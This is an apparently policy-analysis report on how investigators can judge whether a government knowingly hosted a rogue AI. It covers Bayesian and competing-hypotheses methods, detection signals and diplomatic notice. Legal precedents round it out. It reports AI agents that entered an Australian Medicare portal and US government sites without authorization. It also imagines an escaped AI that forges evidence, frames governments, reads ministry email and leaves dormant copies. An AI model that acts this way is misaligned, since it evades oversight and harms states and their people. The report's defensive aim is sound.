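The intercepts are strong evidence against knowledge. Surprise is 18 times as likely under inability to detect as under partnership, and nine times as likely as under tolerance, so the probability that the leaders knew falls from 34% to about 6%. The intercepts are much weaker evidence against willful blindness, because leaders who had avoided finding out might still be surprised when told. The probability of willful blindness rises to 28%.

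### How the calculation can go wrong

The multiplication assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent, so that under any given position, finding one does not make another more likely. Suppose the tax office had also overlooked the AI's shell company, and the investigators gave this failure the same likelihoods as the inspectors' failure. Counting it separately would cut the probability of inability from 37% to 19% before the intercepts arrived. But if all the country's offices are short of staff, one cause explains both failures and the second adds very little evidence. The unpaid tax and illegal walls in Abbottabad raise the same problem. Estimating a single likelihood for the whole group of failures is safer.

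Leaders who think someone is listening can pretend to be surprised. The likelihoods of 0.05 and 0.1 depend on this being rare. If leaders who knew about the AI had an even chance of staging such a call, both figures would rise to 0.5, and the final probability that they knew would be 26% instead of 6%. Before relying on an intercept, investigators should ask whether the speakers had reason to suspect the line was tapped.

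Analysts can also give a single anonymous source too much weight. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, reviewed psychological experiments that bear on intelligence work in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception* (1981). He found that people tend to decide whether a source is reliable and then forget their doubts, so they treat information that is 80% reliable as certain. Suppose that, after the intercepts, an unnamed official says the intelligence chief was helping the AI. If such a source would say this 80% of the time when it was true and 20% of the time when it was false, the probability of partnership would rise only from about 1% to about 4%, and it would rise no further if five newspapers repeated the same official's claim.

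If investigators find no order or payment linking the government to the AI, this counts against partnership only if a partner would have left records they could find. A careful intelligence service might leave none nine times out of ten, so finding none would be only weak evidence. The evidence would be much stronger if a defector had brought out the complete archive of a service that wrote everything down. Even if a partner could have hidden its records skillfully, their absence never favors partnership over inability to detect the AI, because an innocent government would have no such records either.

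Finally, an investigator's dislike of a state can set the priors. If the investigators in the example had started with 30% each for partnership and tolerance and 20% each for willful blindness and inability, the same evidence would have made willful blindness the most likely position, at 43%, with inability at 33%. A hostile prior is sometimes reasonable, for example when a state has sheltered similar threats before. But according to Heuer, people overestimate how far other governments act on deliberate plans, and they overlook blunders and badly executed orders. They also attribute a rival's conduct to its character and their own to circumstances. CIA specialists on the Soviet Union and on China showed the same bias, as each group saw the country it studied as constrained and the other country as acting according to its nature.

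An analyst's dislike of a state can also bias the calculation twice, once in the prior and again in the likelihoods, if the analyst decides that lax inspection must have been deliberate. Analysts can guard against this by having different people set the priors and the likelihoods, and by calculating the result from several priors. If a conclusion holds only when the prior probability of partnership is set at 30%, the evidence has not established it.

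The order in which evidence arrives strongly affects people's judgments, though it makes no difference under Bayes' rule. Heuer describes how impressions formed from unclear early evidence persist after better information arrives. A classified American review of the failure to foresee the 1973 Arab-Israeli war found that analysts compared each day's reports with the previous day's without going back over everything they had. Investigators tracking a rogue AI for months could fall into the same habit, so they should periodically redo the calculation using all the evidence.

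### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Intelligence agencies teach a more familiar method for choosing between explanations, called analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). Heuer designed it for analysts who favor one explanation, find plenty of evidence that fits it, and don't notice that the same evidence fits the alternatives (*Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, 1999).

The chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* sets out eight steps. Analysts list all the reasonable hypotheses, then the evidence and arguments for and against each, including things they would expect to see but don't. They put the hypotheses across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, and judge row by row how consistent each item is with each hypothesis. They then remove items that don't help distinguish between the hypotheses, and rank the hypotheses by how little evidence contradicts them. Finally, they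 check whether the conclusion depends on a few doubtful items, report the likelihood of every hypothesis, and list future events that would show the conclusion was wrong.

Evidence is diagnostic if it helps to distinguish between hypotheses. The chapter compares undiagnostic evidence to a fever, from which a doctor can tell that a patient is ill but not which illness they have. Similarly, the ignored irregularities in the worked example suggest that something is wrong with the government but don't show what.

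Unlike Bayes' rule, the usual ACH scoring system adds up only the marks against each hypothesis. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, point out that a hypothesis with four strong items in its favor and one strong item against it would rank below a hypothesis with almost no support and one mild item against it. ACH also doesn't require analysts to use priors, so in a hosting case it could rank partnership and inability equally even if past cases suggested that inability was far more common.

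Mandel and colleagues tested ACH on 50 British intelligence analysts, half of whom had just been trained to use it. Each analyst had to judge which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common twelve characteristics, such as speaking a certain language, were in each tribe. The researchers used Bayes' rule to calculate the correct probabilities, treating the characteristics as independent.

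The analysts who used ACH were off by an average of 26 percentage points, compared with 21 for those who did not and 33 for random guesses. The difference between the two groups could be due to chance, but it gives no sign that ACH helped. The ACH group was much better at recognizing which clues were useful, but its answers were no better. The probabilities that analysts gave the four tribes should have added up to 100%, but the totals averaged 177% in the ACH group and 154% in the other.

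Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, examined the same analysts' written work. Only 3 of the 25 who used ACH took the sizes of the tribes into account, compared with 13 of the 25 who did not. The method may have drawn attention away from these priors. Most of the ACH group also ignored the instruction to count only the evidence against each hypothesis. Without being told to, 20 of the untrained analysts reorganized the information, mostly into tables much like ACH's.

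A statistical correction worked better. Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaged them across analysts, which cut the error by 61%. An agency judging a host state could do the same with the four positions, as long as its analysts made their estimates separately.

The experiment does not show that ACH is useless in real investigations. The analysts had about 14 months' experience on average, and the task gave them every likelihood and told them that the captive had taken a truth serum. In a hosting case, analysts would spend most of their effort estimating likelihoods and deciding whom to believe. The table could still make them consider a position they would have ignored and leave a record that others can check, although the number of marks in it should not be read as a probability. Agencies have not abandoned such methods, and *Aligning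 Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) proposes using them together with forecasting techniques.

### The estimates before the raid on Abbottabad

In spring 2011, American analysts were trying to determine whether bin Laden was in the house at all, a simpler question than whether Pakistan knew he was there. They had followed a courier to the house, but the occupant could have been another terrorist, a drug dealer or a rich recluse. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, describe a March meeting at which President Obama heard a wide range of estimates. The leader of the CIA team pursuing bin Laden put the chance as high as 95%, while Michael Morell, the agency's deputy director, put it at 60%. Most people said about 80%, but some went as low as 40% or 30%.

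Obama complained that this gave him "not more certainty but more confusion", and by most accounts he treated the odds as 50/50. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that he should have received one number. They compare the problem to drawing a marble from one of two urns, one with 40% red marbles and the other with 80%, without knowing which is which. The chance of drawing red is 60%, and someone who acts as if it were lower is giving extra weight to the first urn for no reason. If the 80% figure seems twice as credible as the 40% figure, the chance rises to 67%.

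The average of 40, 60, 80 and 95 is 69%, well above 50/50. Friedman and Zeckhauser would also have given less weight to the lowest estimate, because it came from a "red team" ordered to be skeptical. The 95% estimate might need discounting too, since the team leader who gave it had invested so much in the search. Morell explained his own caution by comparing the evidence with the case for Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction, which had proved wrong. Friedman said in a radio interview that Obama had ended up giving the most weight to the least credible estimates (WUSF, 2014).

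*The Point Of Probabilities*, on the economist John Kay's website, disputes that Obama ever concluded that the odds were 50/50. It suggests he may have meant only that he had to decide without knowing, in which case he wasn't estimating anything. This is a fair point about what Obama said, but a president who would order a raid at 90% and refuse at 10% still needs to estimate where the evidence lies between them.

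Averaging analysts' estimates works only if they have seen the same evidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser imagine two analysts who each start with a 5% chance that a country will attack its neighbor. One learns of secret arms imports and moves to 30%, while the other learns of unannounced air force exercises and moves to 40%. Each would go higher on hearing what the other knows, so the combined estimate should be above 40%. If the two discoveries are independent, Bayes' rule gives about 84%. In a hosting case, one ally might have the power data and another the intercepts, so they should share the evidence before they average their conclusions.

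Friedman and Zeckhauser also want analysts to say how much their estimate might change if they waited, which they call its responsiveness. Suppose analysts put the chance that bin Laden is in the house at 70%. If they have exhausted every source, they would learn little by waiting a month. If a new operation has a 35% chance of proving that he is there and a 15% chance of proving that he is not, waiting could be well worth the risk that he leaves. The best decision may therefore differ even though the estimate is 70% in both cases.

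Analysts need to give a separate probability for each position a host state might hold. Friedman and Zeckhauser recommend combining different estimates of the same possibility, but they warn against merging different possibilities. Telling a president that a state is "34% complicit" would hide whether the concern was partnership, which might call for sanctions, or willful blindness, which might end once someone presented the evidence.

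### When the AI can fabricate evidence

People already use AI to forge evidence that damages governments. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian influence campaign in Latin America that aimed mainly to harm Ukraine's reputation. Its operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents (Antoniuk, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, 2026). The operators of this campaign and a similar Iranian one told their superiors that news outlets had picked up their false stories (NPR, *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, 2026), but they had reason to exaggerate.

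A rogue AI could fabricate evidence for its own purposes. It might protect its host by forging inspection records or a phone call in which officials sound surprised. It might also plant evidence against a government that was hunting it, or against a distant country to draw attention away from the data center it was using.

The possibility of forgery greatly weakens documents that would otherwise be decisive. Suppose investigators find a memo in which the intelligence chief accepts stolen passwords from the AI. If forgery were impossible, they might have a 30% chance of finding such a memo if the government was a partner and a 0.1% chance if it could not detect the AI. The memo would then multiply the odds of partnership against inability by 300. If there is also a 10% chance that the AI would plant the memo whatever the government's position, those chances rise to about 37% and 10%, and the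 memo multiplies the odds by less than four.

At the end of the worked example, inability was 72 times as likely as partnership. A memo that nobody could have forged would make partnership about four times as likely as inability. If the AI might have forged the memo, inability would still be about 20 times as likely as partnership. As long as an innocent government has a 10% chance of being framed with a forged memo, no memo can multiply the odds of partnership against inability by more than ten, however damning its contents.

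An AI would also have more reason to frame an enemy than a partner. If it would plant the memo on 40% of innocent governments but never on its own partner, finding the memo would be slightly better evidence of innocence than of guilt. But an investigator could use this reasoning to dismiss any evidence. Heuer warns that analysts can make almost anything fit a theory of deception, which is then nearly impossible to disprove. The CIA had this problem when it tried to decide whether Yuri Nosenko, a Soviet defector, was genuine.

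The chapter on *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* gives the opposite warning, that analysts should not reject deception just because they see no sign of it, since a good deception would leave none. It suggests recording how easily someone could have faked each item and who had a motive to do so. Investigators can heed both warnings by estimating the chance of forgery for each type of evidence before they see what it contains. Otherwise they may find forgery plausible only when they dislike the conclusion.

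Investigators should be most careful with evidence that confirms what they already thought. Heuer found that deceptions seldom fail when they reinforce existing beliefs. During the Second World War, British intelligence tried to discredit a German agent it controlled, so that the Germans would trust its other agents more. The Germans refused to believe that the man had changed sides, however blatantly he behaved. A rogue AI trying to frame a government would do best to choose one that the investigators already distrusted.

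The AI could also produce many emails, bank transfers and access logs that all agree. People trust a small, consistent set of evidence more than a larger one with contradictions, although real records usually contain some contradictions. If the AI could have accessed every system that holds these records, it may have created them all, and they should count as one item of evidence. Records from two countries would not be independent either if copies of the AI had access to both sets.

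ACH is especially vulnerable to planted evidence because a single item that contradicts a hypothesis can be enough to reject it. One forged call could lead analysts to reject partnership. Under Bayes' rule, the call would only lower the probability of partnership, by an amount that depends on how easily the AI could have faked it.

Exposing a forgery does not fully undo its effect. In one experiment that Heuer describes, people tried to tell real suicide notes from invented ones, and researchers gave them false scores. The participants kept believing they were good or bad at the task even after learning that the scores had been arbitrary. Officials who had spent a month thinking of a government as the AI's partner might likewise keep distrusting it after the memo proved false. Written calculations help because an analyst can delete the memo and recalculate the probabilities.

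Investigators are likely to use AI to sort through this material, which creates another risk. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) tested 14 leading AI models on data analysis and found that the models most likely to be right under neutral conditions were often the most easily swayed when someone pushed them toward a particular answer. The tests date from early 2026, and newer models may behave differently. But an official who asks a model to confirm that a hostile government is sheltering a rogue AI may get the answer they want. One check is to give the model the same evidence with the country's name changed to that of an ally and see whether its estimates change.

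## Testing a government's claim that it did not know

A government's claim that it did not know about a rogue AI on its territory is more believable if it had no good way to detect one. Suppose investigators think there is a 60% chance that the government was acting in good faith and a 40% chance that it was helping the AI, tolerating it or avoiding the truth. They then learn that the AI ran for six months without any official trying to stop it, as they would expect if the government was at fault. If the government's monitoring had a 90% chance of detecting such an AI in that time, the chance that it honestly missed the AI falls to 13%. If the monitoring had only a 10% chance of detecting it, the chance of an honest miss falls only to 57%. Other states therefore need to know how good a government's monitoring was before they decide whether to believe its denial.

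### The signals open to a government

AI chips pass through customs when they enter a country, but international tariff codes put a server full of them in the same broad category as other computers, so customs officers may not know what is inside unless they ask. Some countries have begun to ask. Malaysia, for example, started requiring permits for exports and transshipments of advanced American AI chips in July 2025. Still, nobody can count the chips well. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024. Nor can a government use import records to detect an AI that rents chips already in the country.

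Electricity use is harder to miss when the operation is large. The European Union requires data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use every year. A server with eight Nvidia H100 chips draws about 10 kilowatts, so the threshold corresponds to roughly 400 chips. The unexplained eight megawatts in the earlier energy ministry example could power about 6,000. But an annual total does not show which tenant used the power, and the EU exempts data centers that serve only defense or civil protection. A single copy of a large model may need no more than a server or two, which would barely change a commercial site's total.

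If the AI rents its computers, the cloud company's records are the most informative. They show whose name is on the account, who pays, and which chips the customer has used and for how long. Cloud companies generally do not look at what their customers run, because customers expect privacy. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who train very large models. The reporting requirement would have done little to help find an escaped model, which needs chips mainly to run rather than to train.

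A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 may improve these records. It requires licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). To know whether it needs a license, a data center operator has to find out who its large customers are. A host government could use that information to look for a rogue AI, but the rule gives operators little reason to investigate small customers or those with no connection to China. License applications go to Washington, so American officials could know more about some of a country's data centers than its own government does.

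Payments are a weaker signal. Banks in most countries must report suspicious transactions, but a company that pays its cloud bill on time does not look suspicious. Payment records become much more useful once investigators have a name and can trace who funded the account.

Network operators can see how much data leaves a building and where it goes, although encryption hides most of the content. The law may also prevent a government's best analysts from examining this traffic. In 2020 Russian hackers broke into American government agencies through SolarWinds software, working partly from servers in the United States. General Paul Nakasone, head of the National Security Agency, told Congress in March 2021 that foreign hackers were exploiting his agency's inability to monitor domestic networks. FireEye, a private security firm, discovered the campaign after months of activity. The victims of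 a rogue AI might likewise notice its traffic before the host government does.

### Small operations and differences in capacity

Most research on checking how countries use AI chips concerns large operations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes six largely independent methods. One uses security features built into the chips, two use monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programs. Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of advanced chips, and warn that engineers have yet to build or properly test many of the technologies. Gruetzemacher calls detection crucial but leaves it out of his framework. He suggests that catastrophic incidents may often be easier to detect than lesser ones, though some could unfold faster than people can make decisions.

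Epoch AI, a research organization, uses satellite images and building permits to track the largest AI data centers, so a government would struggle to claim that it had not noticed one. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had developed software to show which country its chips were in, but installing it was optional. To detect small operations, governments would have to monitor chips much more closely. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, published a draft treaty in November 2025 that would require monitoring of any cluster larger than about 16 H100s. No government monitors its chips that closely, so none can rule out that it is hosting a small rogue AI.

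Tips can reveal an operation of any size. In early 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips, in a case worth about $390 million. Its law minister said that the investigation had begun with an anonymous tip, and that the servers had gone to Malaysia but might not have stayed there. Singapore's regulators are among the most capable in Asia, but they still needed a tip to find the case.

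The United States has also hosted a hostile operation without noticing. From 2020 to 2023, Christina Chapman kept company laptops in her home in Arizona so that North Korean workers abroad could pretend to be in the country. According to the US Justice Department, the scheme brought in more than $17 million and deceived over 300 American companies. A rogue AI would need more powerful machines, but the case is a reason not to assume that a rich state with a large police force must have known what it was hosting.

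Poor countries usually have fewer inspectors and less technical expertise, but they also have less to inspect. In 2025 researchers at Oxford found that only about 32 countries had data centers specialized for AI. A government with a single large data center could check it in a week, while the United States has thousands of data centers of various kinds. In a small country, a foreign company may run the only data center and keep the customer records abroad. The government could then truthfully say it had no records, but it could still ask the company for them.

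Investigators should therefore ask a government which of these signals it collected, how large an operation each would have revealed, and whether anyone was checking them at the time. A denial is most credible when the AI was using a few rented servers, and much less credible when it was using thousands of chips in a building the state owned or had recently inspected.

### How news of the Medicare breach reached Australia's government

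An OpenAI agent's intrusion into an Australian government portal in 2026 shows how slowly a government can learn of something it has no obvious reason to ignore. The case differs from hosting a rogue AI because Australia was the victim and the agent was a test model belonging to a known company. The agent was researching medical spending when it got into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the national health insurance system. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

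On November 23 the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranges into a timeline. The table below adds two later contacts to that timeline, which the Guardian reported, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). The dates are in Australian time. It was still June 18 in the United States when the agent entered the portal.

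| Date | What happened | Who now knew |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent enters the portal | Apparently nobody |
| August 12 | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | OpenAI's security team |
| September 10, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails an inbox that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public | Nobody new, because the email goes unread |
| September 11, 2:12 p.m. | Security staff find the email in a daily check | The agency's security team |
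| September 14 | The team starts checking the claim, and its head alerts other technology executives | The agency's technology executives |
| September 15 | The team confirms the weakness, and the agency notifies the Australian Signals Directorate | The government's cyber intelligence agency |
| September 19 | The news reaches the prime minister's office, nine days after the email | The prime minister's office, the national cybersecurity coordinator and the AI Safety Institute |
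| September 22 | Services Australia first contacts OpenAI for details | Nobody new |
| September 24 | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach from New York | The public |

Stone (2026), in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*, counts 54 days from the breach to when OpenAI discovered it, and 84 days to the email. The email came 83 days after the breach in either country's time, because the count of 84 mixes an American date with an Australian one.

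Services Australia's security center operates around the clock but did not detect the breach. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). OpenAI found the breach only because it was reviewing its agents' past activity after the Hugging Face break-in. By early October, it was using about 7,000 chips to search roughly 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, and had notified over 100 organizations.

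Stone points out that the AI company holds almost all the evidence in a case like this. If a model escaped, its developer might have a record of how it got out but none of what it did afterward. Nobody could then send the host government the equivalent of OpenAI's email, unless a victim or another state traced the AI to its territory.

When Australia "knew" depends on what action was needed. Security staff could protect the portal themselves, so for that purpose the agency knew once they had confirmed the weakness on September 15, four days after reading the email. If the same email had reported an escaped model in a private data center, they would probably have needed a minister to order a shutdown. The government would then have known only when the minister heard, which could easily be a week later.

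OpenAI's knowledge is just as hard to date. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, before the company notified the government. Marles later said he did not know what Altman had known when they met. Altman might have withheld the news, or his security team might not have told him. Investigators face the same uncertainty when a president denies knowing what an intelligence service knew.

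Hashim (2026), in *Hacking is the least worrying part of OpenAI’s Australia incident*, considers the late disclosure more worrying than the hack. OpenAI apologized for it on September 29, as Smalley and Greig (2026) reported in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*. According to Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, Kwon told the hearing that the company had wanted to establish more facts first, but had learned that it was better to share even partial information. A state that has traced a rogue AI abroad must similarly choose between warning the host early and waiting for more evidence. An early warning gives the host more time to act, but is easier to dismiss if the evidence is thin.

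### What the US government knew

Nothing made public so far shows that American officials knew about the Medicare breach before Albanese announced it on September 23 or 24, depending on the time zone. But they had reason to expect something like it after the Hugging Face break-in. In August, former officials also warned that autonomous agents might unintentionally intrude on government systems (DiMolfetta 2026, *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website*).

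On September 25 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also accessed Securities and Exchange Commission websites and Census Bureau data. Elliott and Huo describe the access as unauthorized (*OpenAI says its AI agents probed federal websites without the company's knowledge*, 2026), although the agencies said it had exposed no private data. OpenAI said the information its models obtained was publicly available (CBS News, *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data*, 2026). The disclosure came from the company's review of its own models. The agencies may have noticed something earlier without announcing it, but there is no public evidence that they did.

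The American government therefore seems to have been unable to detect the Medicare breach. The warnings gave it reason to supervise AI companies more closely, but receiving a general warning is different from suspecting a particular breach and avoiding the evidence. The Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent* observes that nobody has suggested Washington ordered the intrusion, and that Australia would have assumed it was deliberate if the agent had belonged to a Russian or Chinese organization. That assumption could have been wrong, because a Chinese company could lose control of an agent in the same way.

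### Notice as a test of will and capacity

A host government can no longer claim ignorance once other states have told it about a rogue AI and given it good evidence. The date they told it is also relevant to due diligence, a state's legal duty to take reasonable steps to stop others from using its territory to harm other states.

To have this effect, notice must contain enough information to act on. The four phone numbers that the CIA gave Pakistani intelligence did not meet this standard, because the CIA did not say whose they were. Whoever gives notice about a rogue AI should name the building or cloud account, explain the evidence and ask for specific steps. They should also send the notice to an official who can order those steps, and keep a record of when that official received it. OpenAI's email contained useful evidence but went to an inbox that staff checked once a day.

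The government's response then gives outsiders evidence they could not get before. If the government finds the AI and shuts it down, it has shown that it was able and willing to do so. If it asks for engineers and lets them into the building, it is probably willing but lacks the skills. If it announces within an hour that no such AI exists, it cannot have looked properly. If it says it has inspected the site but refuses to let anyone see the logs or test the power supply, the inspection may have been a sham, or the site may contain secrets unrelated to the AI.

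A slow reply is weaker evidence. Services Australia took 12 days to contact OpenAI, although the company had offered to brief its security team and was not in a dispute with Australia. A host government could take as long for equally innocent reasons. Silence is more suspicious if the sender has reached the right official directly and the government usually responds quickly to similar warnings.

A claim to have removed the AI also needs checking. Gruetzemacher warns that a hostile system might leave dormant copies on other devices, so a government could honestly report success while a copy remained. If the AI reappears, other states should not accuse the government of lying until they have found out whether it searched for such copies.

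### Russia and the REvil arrests

The United States tested Russia by giving it notice in 2021, after a series of ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. REvil, a Russian-speaking group, attacked the meat company JBS in May. In July it attacked the software company Kaseya, affecting up to 1,500 businesses. On July 9 President Biden told President Putin that the United States expected Russia to act against such groups even if the state did not sponsor them. Biden said he expected Russia to act "if we give them enough information to act on who that is". The Kremlin responded that it had received no requests from American agencies in the previous month.

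American officials then gave Russia names and other information through a group of experts the two governments had set up. In September the FBI's deputy director, Paul Abbate, said there was no indication that Russia had cracked down, but in October a White House official, Anne Neuberger, said Russia had taken some steps. On January 14, 2022, the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, announced that it had searched 25 addresses linked to 14 suspected members of REvil and seized 426 million rubles, other currency and 20 luxury cars. It said it had acted on an American request that identified the group's leader. An American official said that one of the arrested men was responsible for the attack that shut down the Colonial fuel pipeline the previous May.

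The FSB's arrests of REvil members made it very hard to argue that Russia had been unable to stop the group. They are weaker evidence of why it had waited. Russia might have tolerated REvil until arresting its members became useful, or its investigators might have needed several months to build a case. Polish police arrested Yaroslav Vasinskyi, a Ukrainian accused of the Kaseya attack, three months after the attack, but they could do so because he had crossed the border into Poland. When the FSB made its arrests, Russian troops were massing near Ukraine, and many observers thought Moscow was showing Washington what the United States stood to lose in a confrontation.

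Later events did not settle the matter. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and in April a Russian security official said that the United States had closed the two countries' cybersecurity channel. Russian prosecutors tried the men mainly for offenses involving stolen payment card data, not for the attacks on American companies. In October 2024 a court in St. Petersburg sentenced four of them to between four and a half and six years in prison. Another four pleaded guilty and received five years each in June 2025, but the court released them for time served. An American court sentenced Vasinskyi, whom Poland had extradited, to more than 13 years in 2024.

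These outcomes suggest that Russia had little interest in punishing attacks on Americans. But the prosecutors also lost access to American evidence, and most of the victims were in the United States. The result of such a test depends partly on whether the state that gave notice keeps cooperating.

Russia did not extradite any of the men, but this is poor evidence of its attitude because its constitution forbids the extradition of citizens. *Scenario 14* in the International cyber law: interactive toolkit describes a fictional state that denies involvement after hackers on its territory disable hospital systems abroad, but refuses to extradite them. Its constitution would prevent extradition, but it is also hostile to the victim state and would not have cooperated anyway. Other states therefore can't identify a host's motives from its refusal of a request that it could not legally grant. With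 a rogue AI, they should ask for steps that the host's law allows, such as preserving the logs or cutting power to particular machines.

Investigators would also have less time than the Americans had with REvil. The suspects were still at home six months after the Kaseya attack, but an AI might copy itself to another country within hours. A government that took until the next morning to find the right official could fail the test without meaning to protect the AI.

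### When the AI learns of the notice

An AI with access to a ministry's email could read a warning before the minister did. A partner government might pass the warning to the AI, and an honest government might alert it by accident, perhaps by asking the data center's manager for a list of tenants. According to Musharraf's memoir, someone similarly warned A. Q. Khan's people before Pakistani officials searched an aircraft bound for North Korea.

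The FBI had to weigh this danger after the Kaseya attack. It had a key that could unlock the victims' files but withheld it for almost three weeks to avoid alerting REvil to a planned operation, the *Washington Post* reported. The group went offline before the operation began, so the delay did not achieve its purpose.

A leak also makes the host's response harder to interpret. If inspectors find nothing at the site, the government may have warned the AI, the AI may have read the notice itself, or the original evidence may have been wrong. The state giving notice should therefore save its evidence beforehand and keep watching the site's traffic afterward. For example, it might deliver a paper letter to the minister in person. If the traffic stops while only the minister and two advisers know about the letter, one of them may have warned the AI. If it stops just after a clerk scans the letter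 into the ministry's document system, the AI may have found it there. The timing could be a coincidence in either case, so it would not prove who was responsible.

Withholding notice would avoid a leak, but it would also leave an innocent government unable to help. Whether to withhold it depends on how dangerous the AI is and what else other states can do about it.

### The US–China channel for AI incidents

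Governments can give notice faster and more securely if they have agreed in advance how to do it. After President Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Shortly before, according to the Lowy Institute, American forces had been preparing to intercept a ship in the Middle East because they believed China was using it to move parts of a nuclear weapon, when officials discovered that a chatbot had invented the intelligence.

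If either country traced a rogue AI to the other, sending notice through the channel could establish who had received it and when. The receiving government would then find it harder to claim, as the Kremlin did in July 2021, that no request had arrived. It could also use the channel to report that it was investigating, or that it had itself lost control of a model, before the other side mistook an attack by the AI for one by the state.

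Earlier channels have had mixed results. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use a link between their nuclear risk centers for cyber incidents as well. The Obama administration used it in October 2016 to warn Russia about interference in the American presidential election, but Russia continued to deny involvement. In February 2023, after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from the US defense secretary. China said the United States had not created the right atmosphere. A government may refuse to talk because of a wider quarrel, so an unanswered message about a rogue AI would not show that it was protecting the AI.

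The channel would also have to be secure against the AI. If a rogue AI could forge a reply from Beijing saying that inspectors had found nothing, American officials might blame China for a lie it had not told. A phone call would not be enough to confirm the reply, because AI can imitate voices, but diplomats who already knew each other could confirm it in person.

The channel covers only two countries, and an escaped model could easily turn up in a third. Since 2024 the United Nations has maintained a directory of government contacts for serious cyber incidents, and more than 100 countries have joined it. A state that needs to notify a government outside the channel could start with the directory, if the person listed could quickly reach someone with the authority to shut down a data center.

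## What international law requires to be proved

A state that notifies a host government about a rogue AI can later show when that government learned of it, but it must still show that the host broke the law. It may argue that the AI's attacks count as the host's own acts (attribution), that the host is responsible for helping the AI, or only that the host failed to stop the AI when it should have. The third claim is the least serious accusation and needs the least evidence.

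Five judgments of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations court for disputes between states, show what must be proved in these claims. The cases concern mines, smuggled weapons, rebels, hostages and genocide, but lawyers now apply the court's reasoning to cyberattacks. Many of the rules also appear in *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. Courts treat many of these articles as customary law, which binds states because they follow it as law, though the articles are not a treaty.

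### Tolerance: the mines in the Corfu Channel

An accuser who claims that a state tolerated something on its territory must first prove that the state knew about it. The leading case began on October 22, 1946, when four British warships sailed north through the channel between Albania and the Greek island of Corfu. The destroyer *Saumarez* hit a mine in Albanian waters, and the *Volage* hit another while towing the *Saumarez* back to port. By Britain's count, 44 sailors died and 42 were injured. Three weeks later, British minesweepers found 22 moored mines in the channel, all recently laid and of the same German type.

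The International Court of Justice's *Judgment of 9 April 1949* deals with three British accusations against Albania. The first was that Albania had laid the mines itself, but Britain offered almost no evidence of this, and Albania had no navy. The second was that Albania had colluded with two Yugoslav ships to lay them. A former Yugoslav officer testified that he had seen mines loaded onto the ships in the port of Sibenik a few days before the explosions. The judges did not decide whether he was honest, because he had not seen the ships lay the mines. They also refused to infer collusion from Albania's treaty of friendship with Yugoslavia. They held that such a grave charge required "a degree of certainty that has not been reached here".

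Britain's remaining argument was that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge. The judges held that Albania's control of its waters did not by itself prove that it knew of the mines or ought to have known, and did not shift the burden of proof. But they added that a state in this position may have to explain itself, and cannot simply reply that it knows nothing. Because that state controls the evidence, the victim may rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, provided the inferences "leave no room for reasonable doubt".

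Albania's own behavior was one source of such inferences. It watched the channel so closely that it had fired toward British cruisers that May. After the mines were found, it protested to the United Nations about the British minesweepers but not about the minelaying, which would have been a far more serious violation of its sovereignty if done without its consent. Albania also did not investigate the explosions, although Greece immediately set up an inquiry.

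The judges also asked whether the lookouts on the coast could have missed the operation. Naval experts estimated that it had taken at least two hours, with the ships passing within about 500 meters of the shore. On a moonless night in January 1949, the experts had a small, blacked-out motor ship sail past one of the lookout posts, and they saw and heard it clearly. The judges concluded that Albania must have known.

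In the Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for failing to warn British warships about mines in its waters, although the judges never found out who laid them. Albania's lookouts had reported the ships almost two hours before the first explosion. The judges relied partly on every state's duty not to knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states, which is the basis of due diligence.

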